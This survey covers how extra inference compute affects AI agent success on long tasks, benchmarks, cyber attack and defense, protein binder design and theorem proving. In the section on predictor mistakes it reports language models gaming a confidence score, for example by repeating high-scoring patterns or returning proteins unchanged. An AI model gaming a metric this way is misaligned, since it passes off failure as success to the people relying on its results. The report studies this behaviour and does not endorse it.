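The half-life model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

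Some of the data fit a constant risk of failure less well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but a constant risk implies about three times shorter. Human success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant risk implies. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks that long.

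In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, persuaded by a reanalysis of METR's data using the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>). Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls if k is smaller. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and humans had about 0.37.

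With k = 0.6, an agent facing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 6% if the risk of failure were constant. But its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

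*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which a task's length acts like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, doubling the length halves the odds of success, so a 50% success rate falls to 33%. This version also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, almost exactly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this explanation is right, long tasks are harder because they demand more skill, and retrying small steps would help less.

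The risk may also appear to fall only because the average combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The average success rate is then 58% for one-hour tasks, 45% for two-hour tasks and 36% for four-hour tasks. If all tasks shared the same constant risk, a 58% success rate at one hour would drop to 34% at two hours and 12% at four. The average risk therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of either type, however precisely measured, can show that the risk falls within tasks.

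Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any specification. For all five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed to a rising risk. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

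Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the same 24 steps all right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. The success rate of another open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps instead of 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b.

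So the 50-step calculation is too optimistic for these models, because p falls as tasks get longer. At least in arithmetic, starting a new task partway through can fix this, but it requires a verified intermediate result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of short tasks.

### Working past the context window

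A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. A long attempt eventually fills it. Context compaction lets the attempt continue, and *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version:

1. Work on the task, adding each action and result to the transcript.
2. When the space left in the window falls below a threshold, have the model summarise the transcript.
3. Replace the transcript with the summary and the most recent turns.
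4. Carry on working, and repeat as often as necessary.

Partial results survive only if the summary keeps them. *CompactionRL* kept the working model the same and changed only the model writing the summaries, and the success rate changed. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful attempts, compacted them partway through and had agents continue from the summary. Some summaries left out or distorted the state of the task, and agents that had lost progress often repeated work until their budget ran out.

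Compaction may do little damage when the work is stored outside the transcript. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that two models with million-token windows did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. An agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but it can more easily lose a rule that exists only in the transcript, such as an instruction to leave certain systems alone.

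### One long chain or many short ones?

For some problems, no practical number of short attempts can replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies networks made of two separate paths. The model receives a shuffled list of links and must say which of two endpoints connects to a given start. Following a path of length L from link to link takes L − 1 lookups. The paper proves that any method limited to (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer does exactly as well as a coin toss. In its experiments, voting among many such short attempts didn't help.

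The other example has a series of d junctions, each with a short route of length l and a longer route to the next, so the shortest path has length ld. One chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always finds the answer. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, a chain does barely better than chance, because it has to guess the short route at too many junctions. The number of these shorter chains needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with d. Making a chain about a third longer can therefore replace an exponential number of votes.

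In the second example, the proofs treat a model's reasoning as a series of lookups, each starting from a point it has already reached. Real models can reason in other ways, though a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model showed a similar trade-off. The task is also sequential by design.

On ordinary benchmarks, longer attempts have had mixed results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares having a model answer the same question several times independently with having it see its previous answer and try again. Independent answers did better on competition mathematics and programming. The gap remained when a perfect verifier chose the best answer from each set, and when the model could see error messages from failed tests before trying again.

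When models could see their earlier answers, they explored too little. They thought for less time and often repeated themselves. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same faulty program on its fifth, seventh and eighth tries. This lack of exploration was a bigger problem than the longer prompt, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code had no clear effect on accuracy.

Rance and colleagues call such a trap an attractor, a set of answers that the process is unlikely to leave. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, an average of 53.8% of runs entered one within four rounds. The rates were especially high for recursive self-aggregation, between 61% and 89%. Some attractors contain the right answer, and staying in them does no harm. But comparing pairs of runs showed that at least 7.7% contained only wrong answers to questions the same model could answer correctly.

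Switching between different models during a run cut the share of runs that became trapped by 21.2 percentage points on average. It also raised the share of problems for which a correct answer was found by 3.3 percentage points, compared with an equal number of independent attempts. So revising can reach answers that independent attempts miss, provided something keeps the revisions from repeating.

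Lengthening the reasoning before the first answer has worked better. *L1* (2025) trained small models to think for a chosen length and found that longer reasoning almost always beat majority voting that used the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same on long tasks carried out one step after another, where voting helped only a little and far less than step-by-step reasoning. Gu and colleagues' result may differ because their models already had a complete answer in front of them, which they tended to keep.

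### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The broadest measurements of longer attempts come from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI. They compared three successive models from each of two developers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. These models attempted five benchmarks:

- **TerminalBench:** practical computing tasks on a command line.
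- **SWE-Bench Pro:** changes to real software projects.
- **FrontierMath:** very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.
- **Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):** expert questions from many academic fields.
- **HealthBench:** the hard subset of the medical conversations.

The study also used existing AISI data from two cyber benchmarks. Ten models attempted a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system or solve a puzzle to obtain a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, attempted The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

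On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts per task and could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In five attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, or a partial score on HealthBench. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared success at the full budget with success at the budgets other evaluators typically use. Where those budgets varied, they used the top of the range. The last column below gives the average gain in success per tenfold increase in budget.

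| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

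The gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied greatly, with margins of about ±11 and ±10 points. Success on TerminalBench was still rising quickly relative to its budget, but the gain appears small because the budget grew by only 37%. HealthBench gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times larger.

This also explains why two reported results seem to conflict. AISI reports in its summary of the research that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while McFadyen and colleagues report gains of about one point or less on the same benchmarks. Their comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the improvement has happened. Published evaluations of TerminalBench allow anything from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, so an evaluator near the bottom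 of that range would miss much more of the improvement than one near the top.

#### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having plateaued if the slope of its curve at the end of the tested range was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had plateaued at a low level, and Mythos Preview had plateaued near the top.

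On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. On HLE, most curves flattened between the typical budget and the full one. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

Performance can plateau even when a model hasn't used its whole budget. When models received no feedback, the scaffold's rule against repeated answers ended at least 92% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. Many of the models had apparently fallen into attractors like those Rance and colleagues describe. A scaffold that pushed them towards new ideas might have achieved more with the same budget.

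Further submissions sometimes helped more when models were told whether each answer was right. On HLE, they added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points against 12.7, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get most of the benefit on HLE, but only three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

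#### What newer models do better

A higher curve can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. A task was within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it. They analysed six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task.

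Reach increased with each generation on all six benchmarks. It increased most on FrontierMath and capture-the-flag, where the gains were concentrated on harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or HLE.

This doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes models more reliable. A task that an older model would solve once in 1,000 attempts counts here as beyond its reach, so the study doesn't show whether newer models learned to do something their predecessors couldn't or raised a tiny chance of success to a reasonable one.

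AISI also found that, in its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt grew roughly in proportion to the time a person needs for the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If agents succeeded by restarting until every step happened to go right, the number of tokens would grow exponentially with task length. The nearly proportional growth looks much more like the result of agents checking and retrying steps. But the data include only tasks that some agent solved, so any task that needs exponentially many tokens would be missing.

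#### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also examined splitting the budget of one attempt among ten shorter ones, counting the group as a success if any of the ten succeeds.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
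| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

At the full budget, ten short attempts beat one long attempt on every benchmark, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three where models work with tools over many steps. On those three, one long attempt did better at most of the smaller budgets, because a tenth of the tokens was not enough to finish the work. On HLE and HealthBench, which involve no tools, short attempts became worthwhile at much smaller budgets. Using this advantage in practice requires someone to recognise which of the ten answers is right.

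Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt than with several shorter ones. Opus 4.6 also did better this way on TerminalBench. The comparison didn't include the cyber benchmarks, so it doesn't show how an attacker should divide a budget.

All these results come from one simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The scaffold had no tree search and could not move compute between promising and unpromising attempts, so McFadyen and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound. FrontierMath has only 12 tasks, so one or two can noticeably change the averages, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The cyber data came from earlier tests in which models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

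### When more reasoning hurts

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, it sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

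The researchers measured this in two ways. In the first, they told models how much to reason. In the second, they let models choose and sorted five answers to each question by length. With the second method, when questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. That doesn't prove the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when told to reason more, even though its longer answers were less accurate when it chose the length itself.

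The effect depends heavily on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also sorted answers by length, found that longer reasoning correlated with better results on two of four benchmarks, but with worse results on all four once the researchers added misleading material. In *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy first rises with length and then falls as the model begins to repeat itself. Some models reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one.

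McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't show a decline like this, because they credit each attempt with its best answer so far. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct repair tended to keep it. Extra reasoning may replace a right answer with a wrong one unless a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a working exploit, lets the system stop at its first success.

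## Why checking answers limits search

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt solves it, but that only helps someone who can identify the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this, but most other verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. On hard problems, where few attempts are correct, even a verifier with a low error rate can accept far more wrong answers than correct ones.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer along with a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt then produces a correct accepted answer with probability p and a wrong accepted answer with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

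p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, an accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being correct. A thousand attempts produce, on average, one correct accepted answer and ten wrong ones, and a hundred thousand attempts produce about 100 correct and 1,000 wrong.

An accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if f, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, is below about p, the share of attempts that are correct. Harder problems have a lower p, so they need better verifiers. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 99% of the accepted answers will be right, but if one attempt in a thousand is correct, only about 9% will be.

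An imperfect check can still save a lot of work as a filter. Someone with a slow but accurate check would apply it to about 11 accepted answers for each correct one, instead of to 1,000 raw attempts. A second fast check with the same error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%, if the two checks' errors were independent. If both checks made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

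### Resampling against weak tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each set comes with a few tests per task, and an extended version adds many more. The researchers accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those programs were correct.

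A larger share of the accepted programs from weaker models were faulty. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that worked was below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so no amount of resampling could have matched it. The formula predicts this pattern even if f is the same for every model, because a weaker model has a lower p. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code that happens to fit the tests. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One accepted solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

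The researchers also worked out when to stop trying. They gave one point for a working program and subtracted points for a faulty one that passed the original tests. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

Extra attempts can lower overall accuracy in this way because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5, the other half have p = 0.001, and f = 0.01 for both. After one attempt at each task, about 97% of accepted answers are correct, because nearly all come from the easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every task gets an accepted answer, but only 54% of them are correct.

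The models in this study are old, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. For some models, the share of faulty programs rose slowly enough to make more attempts worthwhile. But there is a ceiling for any generation of model, because more attempts don't change p or f. A better model raises p, and a better test lowers f.

### Cheap checks and accurate checks

Verifiers differ in what a check costs and in which wrong answers get through.

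| Verifier | Cost of one check | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Usually seconds of computing | Almost none, though the formal statement may not be the one intended |
| Program crash | One run of the program | Few, though a real crash may be of no use to an attacker |
| Unit tests | One run of the tests | Any program whose faults the tests don't exercise |
| Model as judge | One or more model calls | Plausible errors, including ones the answering model also makes |
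| Laboratory experiment | Materials, staff and days or weeks of waiting | Few, mostly from noise, but the experiment covers only the property it measures |

Of the four checking methods that run on a computer, the proof checker is the most reliable and the model judge the least. A laboratory experiment is more reliable than a model judge but far more expensive than the other four. False reports are also a familiar problem in bug finding, when a model describes a flaw without producing a crash.

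Having a model check its own work avoids the need for an outside verifier. The simplest method is a majority vote among its answers, which works only if the right answer is the most common one, and at p = 0.001 it almost never is. Models can also review a single answer, but they seem to miss many of their own errors, judging by how much outside feedback helped in McFadyen and colleagues' HLE runs.

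### Attack and defense

Attackers can often check their work reliably, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works. A defender investigating a break-in has to work out what happened from records, and a wrong account can look convincing. If this difference holds, extra compute should help attackers more than defenders.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares attack and defense using the same scaffold. The attack tasks are the 39 capture-the-flag challenges of Cybench. For defense, the agent answers the 31 questions in a public exercise built on Splunk, a program for searching security logs. The questions are worth 10,300 points in total and concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. After a wrong answer the agent receives a hint, which reduces the points it can still earn.

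Each model attempted every challenge and question three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. To see how much the higher spending limit helped, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Cybench at $0.80 | Cybench at full budget | Splunk at $0.80 | Splunk at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
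| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

With more inference compute, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points on Cybench, which tests attack, and 2.6 on Splunk, which tests defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash gained 10.3 points on Cybench and none on Splunk. GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained more on Splunk. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra compute lets an attacking agent explore more and recover from more false starts. A defending agent often uses it to run more searches after it has already missed the key evidence.

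The contrast between attack and defense is weaker than the raw gains suggest, because the models started from very different levels on the two benchmarks. At $0.80, Opus 4.8 had 44 points left to gain on Cybench but 9 on Splunk. With more spending, it gained 42% of those points on Cybench and 30% on Splunk. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 30% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a sharp difference on this measure.

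The researchers also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on Splunk with the limit doubled to $4.20, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29. The agent usually stopped before reaching either limit, so the test is weak evidence of what it could have done with more compute. A cap of 250 messages also cut off 14 of the 93 attempts at the higher limit.

Memory also makes the Splunk scores harder to interpret, because the exercise dates from 2017 and its answers are public. Given only the questions and no tools, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. Extra searching can't add much on questions that a model can answer from memory.

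The attack runs were cheap. Kassianik and colleagues put the cost per solved challenge at $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $3.18 for Opus 4.8, but those figures include the cost of three attempts at each challenge. Dividing total spending by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.39 and $1.06 per successful attempt. Refusals limited some models more than cost did. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% in a first run and 87.2% in another after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account.

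This compares hacking puzzles with log analysis, but defenders do other work too. When they look for flaws in their own code, they can check their findings with crashes and working exploits, as attackers do.

### When the real check is a laboratory

In biology, checking an answer accurately usually takes an experiment. Many drugs work by binding to a target, such as a receptor on a cell, and researchers design therapeutic proteins called binders to do this. To find out whether a new design binds, a laboratory has to make the protein and test it, which is too slow to do at every step of a search. Designers therefore guide the search with a structure predictor, a model such as AlphaFold that predicts how two proteins fit together and gives a confidence score.

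*Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) measured how much this kind of search helps. Its system, Proteina-Complexa, turns random noise into a protein in many small steps. The simplest way to use more compute is to generate many proteins and keep those that score well. A guided version, a form of tree search, uses the predictor's scores to choose which unfinished designs to continue.

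Simple resampling beat earlier methods on 12 easy targets, but guided search was necessary on seven hard ones. For three still harder targets, other public methods had found nothing within 32 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Proteina-Complexa searched for more than 100 GPU hours on these and found 15 distinct designs that passed for one target, seven for another and one for the third.

All of these successes are predicted. The confidence score that guided the search was also one of the criteria for success, so the results show how quickly compute finds designs that satisfy the predictor, but not how many of those designs would bind.

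Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions*, tested Proteina-Complexa's designs in the laboratory. In a pooled screen of more than a million proteins from several methods, which took over 140,000 GPU hours to design, Proteina-Complexa found binders for 86 of 127 targets. The researchers also ran smaller single-target campaigns, computing thousands of candidates and testing about 200. Success also varies in other groups' work. The abstract of *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%.

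In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) had two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, design protein binders. Following a long written protocol, the models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design tools and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories then made and tested the designs. Across the 15 targets with usable results, 354 of 1,320 designs bound.

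| Designs | Tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proteina-Complexa, pooled screen, 75 targets | 25,707 | 2.45% |
| Proteina-Complexa, PDGFR | 192 | 63.5% |
| Proteina-Complexa, PD-L1 | 192 | 10.4% |
| Proteina-Complexa, ActRIIA | 192 | 8.3% |
| Claude, 15 targets | 1,320 | 26.8% |
| Claude, TREM2 | 90 | 80% |
| Claude, maltose-binding protein | 90 | 0% |

The pooled figure counts only designs that bound their own target and no other, and it excludes targets where every method failed. The next best method in that comparison reached 1.81%. The screen used a different kind of test from the smaller campaigns, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Even within Claude's campaigns, success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the target.

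The predictors gave little warning of the failures. Claude's designs for maltose-binding protein had a median confidence score of about 0.7, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound. The scores were more useful for choosing between designs for the same target. There, the average precision of a ranking by predictor score was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. (Average precision is higher when the binders are nearer the top of the list.)

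Claude's ranking of its own designs is a rare test of a model's self-assessment against a physical measurement. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound, well above the overall rate. But its ranking closely followed the predictor scores and was not measurably more accurate than they were.

One comparison offers tentative evidence that extra compute helps when a laboratory checks the answers. Mythos Preview designed binders for many targets at once in one campaign and for one target at a time in others. The single-target campaigns used 2.8 times as much compute per target. On the 13 targets common to both approaches, the share of designs that bound rose from 26.7% to 36.7%. Shanehsazzadeh points out that the single-target runs also let the model focus on one target, so the larger budget may not explain the gain. Each campaign ran only once.

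Laboratories also make errors. The two in this study agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Neither tested whether the binders did anything useful once attached.

### Searching for the predictor's mistakes

The formula for accepted answers assumes that f stays fixed. That is reasonable for independent attempts, but a search guided by a predictor's score moves towards whatever scores highly, including wrong answers, so more search can raise f.

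*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022) optimized protein sequences against the structure predictor AlphaFold2 and tested 150 with high confidence scores. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 rated highly despite their unrealistic physical properties. They then used a separate network to generate new sequences for the same shapes, and checked dozens of candidates per shape with AlphaFold2 instead of hundreds, which left less opportunity to exploit the predictor's errors.

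Language models find similar loopholes. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), models optimizing a predictor's confidence repeated short patterns known to score well, added long runs of a single harmless building block, or made trivially short proteins. When given a natural protein to improve, they sometimes returned it unchanged. The researchers responded with written feedback that ruled out these tricks, but such feedback works only for tricks that someone has noticed.

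A common defense is to check designs with a predictor that the search didn't use. *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* argues that two independently trained networks are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer. The evidence supports using a second predictor, but requiring the two to agree would throw away most of the good designs along with the bad. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProtDBench*, ran several predictors on a large set of designs with known laboratory results and kept the top 1% according to each. The predictors picked out largely different true binders, and few binders made every list. A searcher can make up for this loss by generating more candidates, so extra compute does improve accuracy here.

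Better predictors help more directly. On an earlier set of 3,532 laboratory-tested designs, Shanehsazzadeh reports an average precision of 0.55 for AlphaFold3 and 0.66 for a combination of three newer models. Gains like these come from new models and new laboratory data, and they would raise a search's success rate without increasing its budget.

### Consequences for biological forecasts

When a predictor scores the designs, scores can keep rising with compute per attempt while the share of designs that work in the laboratory stays flat or falls. Forecasters who want to use these scores to predict biological capabilities need laboratory results at several levels of compute. For protein binders, the closest evidence so far comes from Mythos Preview, which was run once at each of two budgets.

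When a group can test only a few designs, its hit rate matters more than the number of candidates it can compute. If designs succeed or fail independently, 30 tests give a 45% chance of at least one success at a 2% hit rate, and a 96% chance at 10%. Extra compute helps a lot if it raises the hit rate from 2% to 10%, but very little on a target like maltose-binding protein, where the predictor gives good scores to designs that don't bind. Pooled screening eases this limit for properties that a laboratory can measure in bulk, as Didi and colleagues did with binding.

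Binding is also an unusually favorable case because predictors of protein structure draw on decades of public data and laboratories can measure binding outside living organisms. Success at binder design is therefore weak evidence about properties that are harder to measure or have less data. Forecasts for those properties should track the quality of the predictors and the speed of laboratory testing at least as closely as the price of compute.

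## Theorem proving and cryptanalysis

The proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, so formal theorem proving is the cleanest test of what search can do. It avoids the two difficulties of protein design, where laboratory tests are slow and a search can exploit errors in the predictors.

However, Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, and that statement can be a wrong translation of the original mathematics. Hubert and colleagues built a translator to produce practice problems for AlphaProof. On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its first translation of a problem was correct 60% of the time. People wrote the statements for AlphaProof's benchmarks by hand.

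### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof builds a tree of Lean states, starting from the statement it has to prove. A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the search. For any state, it suggests tactics to try and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. One round of the search goes like this:

1. Follow the most promising tactics down the tree to a state that the search has not yet expanded.
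2. Have the network suggest several tactics for that state.
3. Run each tactic in Lean. Discard the invalid ones, merge any that lead to the same state, and add the new states to the tree.
4. Pass the network's estimate of the remaining steps back up the path, so that it influences the next round.

The rounds continue until the search finds a proof or a disproof, or uses up its budget. Lean then rechecks the finished proof from the beginning.

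To decide which tactic is most promising, AlphaProof gives each tactic *a* a score, which in slightly simplified form is

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

Q(a) is higher when fewer steps seem to remain. π(a) is the network's confidence in the tactic, N(a) is how often the search has already followed it, N is the total for all tactics at that state, and c sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the search has followed a tactic with π = 0.6 on 99 of 100 visits and has never tried another with π = 0.05. Leaving out c, the second term is 0.06 for the frequently used tactic and 0.5 for the untried one. The search will try the untried tactic next unless the other is clearly getting closer to a proof.

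Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need a proof. AlphaProof then works first on the part that looks hardest. It can return to any earlier state until the budget runs out.

### What more compute bought

Hubert and colleagues measured compute as time on a TPU, Google's AI chip. They tested AlphaProof on miniF2F (high-school competition problems), past IMO problems other than geometry, and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

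| Average compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute rises 360,000-fold from the first row to the last. The solve rate rises by 25 points on the IMO problems and 28 on the Putnam, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. It doesn't plateau on either set, but each further point takes more compute than the one before. If the IMO trend continued, solving the remaining problems would take more than a billion times the compute in the last row.

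The results in the last two rows come from a different method. When ordinary search fails, a Gemini language model writes variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands per problem. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the target together. Some variants are easy enough for it to solve, so it can learn from solving them even while every attempt at the target fails.

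This stretches the definition of inference compute, because the network itself changes. For a forecaster, it still belongs on the compute-per-attempt curve, since the user chooses to use it on one particular problem. It also means that a user may be able to get more from a model after ordinary search plateaus.

The gains depended heavily on the subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. At the 2024 IMO, it likewise proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of test-time training for each, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. For the problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, another model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

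### A better prover or more attempts?

Other provers write a whole proof at once and rely on repeated attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192, so 256 times as many attempts added 6.5 percentage points. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.1% with 32 attempts. It reached 90.4% when it could use Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. Better training and error correction therefore raised the score roughly as much as thousands of extra attempts by the older model.

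The difference was larger on harder problems. Hubert and colleagues counted DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs, which covered 5.3% of the Putnam test set. AlphaProof solved 27.9% of the set using two TPU-minutes per problem.

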